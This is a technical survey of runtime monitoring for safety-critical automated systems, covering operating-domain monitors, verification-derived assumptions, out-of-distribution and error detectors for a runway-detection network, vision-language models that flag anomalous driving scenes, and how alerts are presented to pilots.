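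A monitor could have caught the problem in flight too. It might have raised an alert when the number passed 80% of its limit (about 26,200) and switched off the alignment function, which the rocket did not need.

### Turning an assumption into a monitor

A safety case for an automated car might assume that "the camera can see far enough ahead for the car to stop". Before software can check this assumption, the designers have to choose a signal that shows whether it holds and decide how often to update that signal. They also need a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a rule about who makes each decision.

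The threshold comes from the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 72 km/h | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 90 km/h | 12.5 m | 62.5 m | 75 m |
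| 108 km/h | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

At 108 km/h, the camera must therefore be able to detect a stopped vehicle at least 105 metres away. A monitor that waited until the range fell to 105 metres would act too late, because fog can thicken while the monitor is still confirming the problem. Suppose the range shrinks by 10 metres per second as the car enters a fog bank. The monitor estimates the range once a second and waits for three low estimates in a row to avoid false alarms. This can take up to three seconds, in which the range falls by 30 metres, so the threshold has to be 135 metres. The complete monitor looks like this:

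| Part | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera can detect a stopped vehicle in time for the car to stop |
| Signal | Estimated detection range, updated once a second |
| Threshold | Stopping distance at the current speed plus 30 metres |
| Response and deadline | Start slowing within three seconds of the range crossing the threshold |
| Who decides | The software slows the car without asking; the responsible human decides whether to continue the journey |

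Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared is enough at first. After five seconds the car has slowed to 72 km/h and needs 50 metres to stop, while the camera's range is still 55 metres. If the fog keeps thickening at the same rate, the range falls to 30 metres after 7.5 seconds and the car has to brake harder.

The calculation assumes a certain level of grip. On ice that limited deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 240 metres to stop from 108 km/h, but the fog monitor would still raise no alert at a range of 150 metres. The system therefore needs a separate monitor for grip.

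### Monitoring the operational design domain

An operational design domain collects many such conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide it into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists parameters, such as speed, altitude or time of day, and their permitted ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on one another; for example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

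Separate limits for each condition can permit dangerous combinations. If a car's domain allows speeds up to 108 km/h and detection ranges down to 50 metres, it allows both at once, although the car needs 105 metres to stop from 108 km/h. The domain has to include the relationship between speed and detection range.

Some conditions are easy to monitor, such as speed, time and location, because the car has a speedometer, a clock and a map. The absence of fog is much harder to confirm, because a camera may detect no obstacle either when the road is empty or when fog is hiding something. On an empty road, the camera also does not measure how far away it would have detected a vehicle.

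The car can estimate this distance from mapped objects, for example by recording how far it is from each road sign when the camera first recognises the sign. But if the signs are 500 metres apart, a car at 108 km/h gets a new estimate only about every 17 seconds. In the fog bank above, the range would fall by 170 metres in that time. Lane markings are visible more continuously, but they lie flat on the road and can be worn or wet, so losing sight of them does not prove that there is fog. Reflective signs can make the estimate too long, because the camera may recognise one well before it could detect a person in dark clothes. Weather reports cover whole districts, so they may miss a fog bank that is only a few hundred metres long.

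Weather and light still matter, because detection can get much worse in fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on recorded road images and sorted the results by weather and light. It found 65% of the people in the images overall, and also 65% in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. With so few people, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, but the overall figure doesn't show this drop. A car takes many images as it approaches a person, so a miss in one image is less serious than it sounds, but fog can hide the same person in all of them.

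People had labelled the weather in those images, but a car would have to work it out itself. Herd and colleagues simulated the mistakes it might make by counting some clear-day results as foggy ones. Even a few wrong labels made the detector look noticeably better in fog, because there were so few real foggy results to outweigh them.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain early in development, before anyone has much operating experience. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving it from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and a bell-shaped function around the point gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1. The method combines the scores as follows:

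α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

For example, if a new condition scores 0.6 against one recorded situation and 0.5 against another, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Designers use held-back recordings to set the threshold, based on the share of valid situations they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they know of conditions outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until those conditions score low enough.

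The method was tested on two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose real domains were already known. It used 622,110 recorded states for the first and 385,925 for the second, and the threshold was set to exclude 10% of valid recordings. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

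Used as a monitor, this would rarely accept a condition outside the domain, but it could raise many false alarms in valid conditions that are missing from the recordings. The researchers drew many of the test conditions at random, so ordinary flight could produce far fewer false alarms.

The method has another limit that more data would not remove. It identifies the conditions in which a system has operated, which may differ from those in which it is safe. If a fleet often drove too fast in fog and happened to avoid accidents, the derived domain would include those conditions. Christensen and colleagues therefore treat the result as one piece of evidence for a safety case, not as a replacement for experts' exclusions. The score still gives a useful early warning, because it declines gradually as conditions move away from those in the recordings.

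### Getting assumptions from formal verification

Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of a system meets a requirement in every case the model allows. The proof depends on precise assumptions, so these are good things to monitor.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tried this on a simulated service robot that makes deliveries while an obstacle moves towards it. The requirement was that the robot must never be moving when a collision happens. They modelled the robot and the obstacle as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks, and used a program called UPPAAL to check every possible behaviour. The robot brakes when the gap to the obstacle shrinks to the sum of three distances:

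- the robot's own braking distance
- the distance the obstacle can cover at its maximum speed while the robot brakes
- a buffer for delays in the robot's information

The proof holds only if the obstacle never exceeds an assumed maximum speed, which was 0.2 metres per second in the simulation. A monitor measured the obstacle's actual speed and made the robot brake if the obstacle exceeded that maximum within a set reaction radius.

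In a simple test with one lane and one moving obstacle, the monitor kept the robot safe in some situations that the proof did not cover. Collisions still happened when the obstacle moved much faster than assumed, or when the reaction radius was too small, even if the obstacle kept to the assumed speed. For example, if the robot takes three seconds to brake, an obstacle moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, but one moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. The monitor therefore has to detect the faster obstacle at least 0.9 metres farther away. Designers have to decide how badly an assumption might fail as well as how the system should respond.

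A learned component is harder to cover, because nobody can write an exact model of what it will output. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids modelling the component. Its example is TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images of a taxiway to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line and how far it has turned. A controller uses the estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

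The method first checks that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct. It then lets the network output anything, works backwards from every unsafe position, and removes each sequence of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences are the assumption. During operation, a monitor can compare the network's output with these sequences and stop the aircraft when the output departs from them, without needing the aircraft's true position.

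With three position bands and three heading bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, but the monitor needed only 7. With 101 position bands, the model had 92,709 states, and the monitor, which took 82 seconds to generate, had 301. A separate check with the program PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the 7-state monitor never broke either rule.

The monitor reduces availability because its interventions stop the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. Over a long enough run, the probability of at least one intervention approaches 1, though it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network. In one set of measurements, when the aircraft was on one side of the taxiway, the network placed it in the middle band 68% of the time. An operator would have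 to decide whether the monitor's stops were acceptable at a busy airport.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. If the network always reports that the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, the monitor never flags an error, because the modelled aircraft starts in the centre and goes straight when steered straight. A real aircraft could drift in a crosswind or with a flat tyre, and the monitor would miss this because it relies on the model without checking it against the aircraft's actual movement. Comparing the predicted movement with measurements from an inertial unit could provide that check.

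### Safety performance indicators

Some evidence that an assumption is failing appears only over many journeys. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car's safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it stays at least one metre away from them. Coming closer need not hurt anyone, but frequent violations suggest that something is wrong.

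The same count can indicate different problems in one car and in a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one violation per 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A car with four violations in 500 encounters has had eight times as many as expected, and its sensors may be dirty or faulty. But a car with nothing wrong has about a 1 in 570 chance of four or more violations in 500 encounters, so in a fleet of 1,000 cars, one or two can be expected to reach that count by chance.

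Now suppose those 1,000 cars have 600 violations in total over 500,000 encounters, when the safety case allows 500. If violations are independent, chance would rarely add more than about 70, so the safety case's claim is probably wrong. No single car need look unusual, since the average is only 0.6 violations per car instead of 0.5. Cleaning sensors will not fix this, so engineers have to correct the design or the safety case.

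An indicator like this is a leading indicator because it gives advance warning. Lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, measure how well the system has performed so far. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

### Safety cases that change with operating data

A safety case written before deployment can go out of date without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, lists changes in hardware, software, calibration, human behaviour and task scope among the causes. Several research groups want to connect the safety case to monitors so that operating data can update it.

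*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes attaching machine-readable labels to each claim in an assurance case. A label can name the condition to monitor, the minimum acceptable confidence in the claim and the resources needed to produce new evidence. If a monitor finds a violation, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. Engineers then work out which other claims are affected and decide whether to repeat a proof, run a simulation or review the evidence by hand.

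So far they have built only the part that works before deployment, leaving the monitors that would run during operation for future work. When an engineer changes a formal requirement, their software repeats the verification and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. They demonstrated this on an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. An earlier prototype, described in *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), can evaluate a safety case from operating data. Its case study is an underwater vehicle.

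Herd and colleagues (2026) update the numbers that support a claim. Their method counts successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions, starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Finding 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk therefore gives an estimate of 6/24, or 25%. The detector missed the only truck in the images taken in fog at night, which gives an estimate of 1/3 instead of zero, with a high stated uncertainty. If the system estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the failure count for clear weather.

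In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers had set. The other tests used recorded images, so they do not show how the method would work on a moving vehicle. Estimates for rare conditions also update slowly. Fewer than one in a thousand people in the images appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and a fleet that avoids fog will collect even less data about it.

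Updates can be dangerous if they relax limits automatically. A few hundred journeys without an accident provide little evidence about a failure that happens once in a million journeys. A cautious design could let the software narrow its operating conditions immediately when the evidence gets worse, but require engineers' approval before it widens them.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to these methods is that a system can only monitor assumptions that someone has written down. The accidents support this objection. Ariane 5's trajectory was missing from the specification of its inertial units, and a team that overlooked the trajectory would probably not have thought to monitor it. Formal verification helps by exposing the assumptions a proof needs, but it cannot expose a condition that the model leaves out, such as the crosswind on the taxiway.

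Broad indicators are a partial solution, because they can show that something is wrong without identifying which assumption failed. An automated car could count how often it replans its path, how often a human intervenes, or how often its checks reject sensor readings. Suppose it normally replans twice an hour, then replans nine times in one hour. If the events are independent, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 4,200 hours. The cause could be a badly calibrated sensor, an outdated map or a kind of road that nobody considered.

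Heavy traffic could also raise the number of replanning events, even when nothing has failed. These events tend to come in clusters, so the real false alarm rate would be higher than this calculation suggests. Designers can compare the count with counts from other journeys on the same road at the same time of day, but this requires a lot of data. Because the indicator does not identify the cause, the car can only respond in a general way, by slowing down, leaving larger gaps and telling the responsible human.

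Some failures make a system replan less often. A car that cannot see obstacles in fog has less reason to replan, so its journey may look unusually smooth. Intervention rates have a similar weakness, because people intervene only when they notice a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that intervention gives little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. A monitor should therefore also treat an unexplained fall in either rate as a possible warning.

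Broad indicators also need time to build up evidence. Ariane 5 behaved normally until about a second before it lost its guidance, so there would have been almost no unusual events to count. For slower problems, engineers can study the logs, identify the missing assumption and add a monitor for it, though this helps later journeys more than the one on which the problem first appeared.

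## Can a learned perception system recognise inputs it was not trained for?

Automated cars use neural networks to detect people and signs in camera images, and engineers are developing similar networks to detect runways for aircraft. These networks learn from example images, so their safety depends on the assumption that the images they receive in use will resemble those examples. This assumption is hard to turn into a threshold. When it fails, the network usually still produces an output, often with a high confidence score.

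### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classifier calculates a score for each class it was trained on, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a frog and scores it 4 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax gives e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95%, for dog. This means only that the image scored much higher for dog than for cat, and the network has no output for "neither".

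Confidence can rise as an image becomes stranger. If both scores double on an unusual image, to 8 and 2, the confidence in "dog" rises to 99.8%. Training adjusts the scores only on the training images, so nothing keeps them low on other images.

The simple checks that work for an altimeter are little help here. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and almost any value is plausible for any one of them. Whether they show a runway depends on how thousands of pixels relate, and engineers use a network because they cannot write those relationships as rules. A range check would catch a dead camera that sends a black image, but not a taxiway that the network has mistaken for a runway.

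### Three things a monitor can look for

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of input that a monitor might reject:

- inputs outside the operational design domain, which come from conditions the system was never meant for
- out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the network's training data
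- out-of-model-scope inputs, on which this particular network gives a wrong answer

Two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so they can have different model scopes. These invented examples for a runway detector show how the three kinds differ. The detector's domain is clear daylight, up to 3 nautical miles from the runway.

| Image | Inside the domain? | Like the training data? | Network right? |
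|---|---|---|---|
| A runway from 3.2 nautical miles, which looks much as it does from 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A runway in pale desert, when all the training runways had green fields around them | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ordinary approach on which the network marks a parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |

A network can misclassify familiar images, even those it was trained on. The network used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

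### One monitor of each kind

Dario and colleagues built all three monitors for a camera system that detects the runway during landing. A complete system would use the runway's place in the image to calculate the aircraft's position.

The domain monitor checks whether six quantities are within set ranges. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path 2.2 to 3.8 degrees above it and no more than 4 degrees to either side. At 3 nautical miles, the vertical limits are roughly 700 and 1,210 feet above the runway. Roll and yaw must be within 10 degrees either way, and pitch must be between 8 degrees nose-down and level. If any quantity is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

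Engineers can easily inspect and test such rules. But the position has to come from another source, such as satellite navigation, so spoofing could cause the monitor to give wrong results. The monitor also never examines the image. The stated domain excludes fog and rain, but the monitor could not check for them because the image collection had no weather records.

The monitor for unfamiliar images uses four properties: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and edge amount (how much of the image consists of sharp boundaries). It works as follows:

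1. Calculate the four properties for every training image.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property, and set a lower and an upper limit that cut off the extremes, for example the outer 1%.
3. Calculate the same properties for each new image, and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

Fog tends to reduce saturation and edge amount, while electronic noise adds false edges. However, if each of the eight limits excludes 1% of the training images, the monitor can reject up to 8% of ordinary images. It also tests each property separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of normal values.

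The third monitor examines the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. Dario and colleagues took these from the last layer before the output:

1. Run the network on the training images and keep the features of the correct detections only.
2. Divide them into groups of similar detections.
3. For each group, record the lowest and highest value of every feature. These limits form a box.
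4. Accept a new detection only if its features are inside one of the boxes.

For example, suppose three correct detections have the features (2.0, 0.5), (2.3, 0.7) and (2.6, 0.9). The box runs from 2.0 to 2.6 on the first feature and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second, so the monitor rejects a detection at (1.0, 1.5). If the designers had also included a wrong detection at (0.4, 1.9), the box would have stretched far enough to accept it. When Guérin and colleagues tested this effect on image classifiers, leaving out the misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed how many of the monitor's rejections were justified.

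Other monitors use a single score. The simplest rejects an answer when its softmax confidence is below a threshold. An energy score uses the size of the network's raw outputs, which softmax discards. Distance measures compare an image's features with those of the training images. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. It uses the same formula as the innovation test for several readings at once.

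### The runway-detection experiment

The experiment used a public collection of synthetic landing images made with Google Earth Studio. Its creators had intended it for this task, but only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (about 64%) met the position and attitude limits, so Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and checked it during development on 1,458 images of five other runways. Keeping each runway in one group prevented near-identical images from making the detector look better than it was.

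The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images outside the domain. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a rectangle that didn't match the true one closely enough. The area the two rectangles shared had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together, so a rectangle of the right size but shifted sideways by 18% of its width would fail.

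The results use three measures. Suppose a network processes 100 images and gets 20 wrong:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (20 images) | 8 images: safety gain 0.08 | 12 images: residual hazard 0.12 |
| Network right (80 images) | 16 images: availability cost 0.16 | 64 images: normal operation |

Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor stops an error. Residual hazard is the share on which it lets an error through, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct answer. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate.

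On the ordinary test images, the results were as follows:

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Domain rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Feature boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Domain rules and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Domain rules and feature boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
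| Image properties and feature boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Much of the gain came from using fewer images. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images without monitors, and still wrong on 17.7% of those that got through all three.

The detector was right on 78% of the images that the domain rules rejected, and on 79% of those that the image-property limits rejected. It was right on 80% of images overall, so these two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. The feature boxes did better, since the detector was right on only 62% of the images they rejected. The domain rules still have a purpose, because the safety case contains no evidence about images outside the domain, even if the detector does well on them.

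Dario and colleagues then altered all the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the domain rules could not detect the changes. This table gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order, for the weakest and strongest versions:

| Change to the images | Errors with no monitor | Image properties | Feature boxes |
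|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.043 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.215 / 0.085 |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Out of focus, weak | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.192 / 0.082 |
| Out of focus, strong | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Fog, weak | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
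| Frosted blur, weak | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.220 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.223 / 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, strong | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Noise, weak | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The zeros for the image-property limits occur because the monitor rejected all or nearly all of the images. In strong fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for conditions this rare.

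Medium-strength frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 0.386, but the image-property limits still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as before the blur. The blur evidently left the four properties mostly within their normal ranges.

The feature boxes caught only 6% of the errors in strong noise. They depend on features that the detector calculates, so noise can be a shared cause of failure in the detector and its monitor. The method also has no detection to test when the detector finds no runway.

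The experiment tested simple monitors with one detector and synthetic images, so more sophisticated monitors may do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors do not yet have high enough availability for safety-critical use.

### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

Researchers usually judge out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that detectors should instead be judged by how well they catch the network's errors. They tested this argument by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three common image collections with nine unfamiliar sets, which covered new kinds of object, altered images, and images altered to deceive the network. They used two networks, which gave 54 cases.

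The perfect OOD detector missed some of the network's errors because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. These cases should suit an OOD detector best, because every answer the network gave about the unfamiliar images was bound to be wrong. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

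The problem can be much worse in normal use, where unfamiliar images are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network gets 94% of familiar images right and all unfamiliar ones wrong. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the network makes 100 errors on unfamiliar images and 594 on familiar ones in every 10,000 images, so the same detector catches only 14% of them.

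A perfect OOD detector can also reject many correct answers. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that classed all the brightened images as unfamiliar would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar, whereas anyone with the correct labels can count the network's errors.

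*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods that were better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs did not necessarily catch more errors on familiar kinds of image. None of the advanced scores it tested consistently beat plain softmax confidence. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found OOD methods poorly suited to catching errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends judging every confidence score by how well it separates a network's failures from its correct answers.

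One reply is that a monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs and still be judged by the errors it catches. The 2022 argument and the runway experiment have three authors in common, and in that experiment the image-property limits stopped far more errors than the feature boxes did on most of the altered images. A more cautious argument for rejecting unfamiliar images is that a few correct answers on them are weak evidence that the next will be correct. Designers also cannot measure the error rate in conditions for which they have no labelled images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes testing systems on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, which would count both kinds of error.

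A newer approach checks whether the network has found the parts of the image it needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke a runway network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across four sources of images, as a runway edge should, and as style if it varied with things like haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, most of them content, to decide whether the network has recognised enough of the runway to be trusted.

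On an artificial test set, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of acceptable from unacceptable images. One advantage is that engineers can see which patterns were missing. But the score does not show how often the monitor would reject acceptable images at a particular threshold, and the network may still misplace the runway's corners even if the runway's edges are recognised. From several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

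### Asking a model whether the scene makes sense

Some failures involve familiar objects in an unfamiliar role. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Tesla that detected active traffic lights when they were cargo on a truck. The brightness and edges of such an image can be normal, and the network is right that it contains traffic lights, but treating them as signals is a mistake. Researchers call these cases semantic anomalies and have begun to test whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, can recognise them.

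Early results were weak. Ronecker and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, frames from a driving simulator. The model flagged 33% of the frames with an anomaly and 3% of those without. It flagged 62% of the frames with plainly strange objects, such as an elephant on the road, but only 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard. An alternative method compared each object's features with those from normal driving. It detected 44% of the anomalies with 17% false alarms. The false alarms often came from flagging an entire harmless object, such as a streetlight.

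More structured questions help the model detect anomalies. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) first had the model separately describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light, then judge the image together with these descriptions. This raised the share of anomalies detected by about 18.5 percentage points. Because the method takes five queries per image, they used it to label about 10,000 real images, had people correct some of the labels, and trained a smaller model to answer in one step.

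The smaller model detected 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of all images correctly. If half the test images were anomalous, it gave false alarms on about 3% of the normal images. At that rate, a car that checked one image a second would have about 115 false alarms an hour. The test images came from a collection of difficult scenes, so ordinary driving might produce fewer.

Results on video have been less encouraging. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from Nvidia on five-second stretches of clips made for the British driving theory test. The model flagged 51 of 66 stretches with a hazard (77%), but also 84 of 180 normal ones (47%), so only 38% of its alerts were correct. It missed both of the researchers' targets, which were to detect at least 90% of hazards and to have at least 80% of alerts correct. Each answer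 took about half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about 25 seconds per frame before the researchers optimised the software.

One method of compressing the model to 4-bit numbers cut the share of hazards it detected to 11%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%, because it called most stretches normal, and most of them were. The same method had worked slightly better than an 8-bit version on still images, so a test on still images would not have revealed the problem. Engineers therefore need to test the exact version that will run in the vehicle, on the kind of input it will receive.

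Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alerts in a row. But neighbouring five-second stretches of video overlapped by three seconds, so false alarms could easily occur in a row too, as they do with smoothed sensor readings.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the car responded correctly. This is more useful than checking whether the scene is unusual, because an unusual scene need not be a problem if the car handles it well. The model views a clip without its ending and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares the prediction with what the car did. In one example, the model recognised that a stop sign was part of a billboard and predicted that the car should continue. The car braked to a halt from about 45 miles per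 hour, so the monitor flagged an anomaly.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 85 of 110 wrong responses, while the same model judging the video in one step caught 59. The method also raised more false alarms, flagging 15 of the 125 correct responses, compared with 9 for the one-step approach. A variant that used hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it ignored a real hazard, such as a charged fire hose across the road.

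That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. A monitor this slow could help engineers find mistakes in recorded journeys but could not warn anyone in time to prevent a collision. To work in a moving car, it would have to be much faster and judge the planned manoeuvre before the car carried it out. Adejumo and colleagues have not yet tested this.

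## When and how should automation call out an abnormality?

A monitor that takes 47 seconds to assess a road scene is too slow to warn a driver in time, but a fast alert can also fail if it omits the cause of the problem. On Air France flight 447, the alerts came within seconds and listed the functions the aircraft had lost, but did not mention the false airspeed readings that caused the losses. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the crews got no alert that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, because the alert was defective.

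### What a call-out should contain

A useful call-out covers five things: what is abnormal, how sure the system is, what it has stopped trusting, what it is doing, and what the human must do by when. Suppose an aircraft should be at 11,000 feet, but its left altimeter has stuck at that value and the autopilot has let the aircraft sink to 9,000. High ground lies 12 nautical miles ahead. The automation finds the fault, levels off and tells the pilot:

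| Part | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| What is abnormal | Left altimeter stuck at 11,000 feet; the aircraft is at 9,000 |
| How sure the system is | Very: the right altimeter and the satellite altitude both show about 9,000 |
| What it has stopped trusting | The left altimeter, and the vertical speed from the same static port |
| What it is doing | Holding 9,000 feet on the right altimeter |
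| What the human must do by when | Approve a climb to 11,000 feet within two minutes |

The terrain sets the deadline. At 240 knots, or 4 nautical miles a minute, the aircraft reaches the high ground in three minutes. Climbing 2,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute takes one of those minutes. If the pilot had only seconds, the call-out would have to start with the action, and the explanation would have to appear on the screen instead.

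People need to know both that something has failed and what it is. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect automation failures, describes a 1968 simulator study in which autopilots failed during final approach. Some pilots misidentified the failed axis (pitch or roll, for example), some disengaged the wrong axis, and some switched off the whole autopilot.

Knowing how confident the automation is helps the pilot decide how far to rely on its message. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose that automation share its hypotheses and its level of confidence with the pilot. Stating a confidence level helps only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the faults that a system reports as 90% certain should turn out to be real.

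### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and the monitor always detects it but also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the monitor will raise one real alarm and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. In a career of 20,000 hours, a pilot would get about 20 false alarms and have an 18% chance of ever encountering the fault.

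The monitor already catches every fault, so better detection would not change this. To make half the alarms real, designers would have to cut false alarms to one in 100,000 hours. The proportion also depends on the conditions. Ice in the airspeed probes, for example, might occur once in every 1,000 hours of flight through ice crystals. With false alarms still at one in 1,000 hours, half the alarms in those conditions would be real, and the system could state a higher confidence.

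An alarm that is usually false can still deserve a response. Suppose that ignoring a real fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a quick look at another instrument. If one alarm in a hundred is real, ignoring an alarm does on average ten times as much harm as a look, so the look is worthwhile. A sudden steep climb that does 50 times as much harm as a look is not worthwhile. When there is time, a doubtful alarm should therefore prompt a quick check first.

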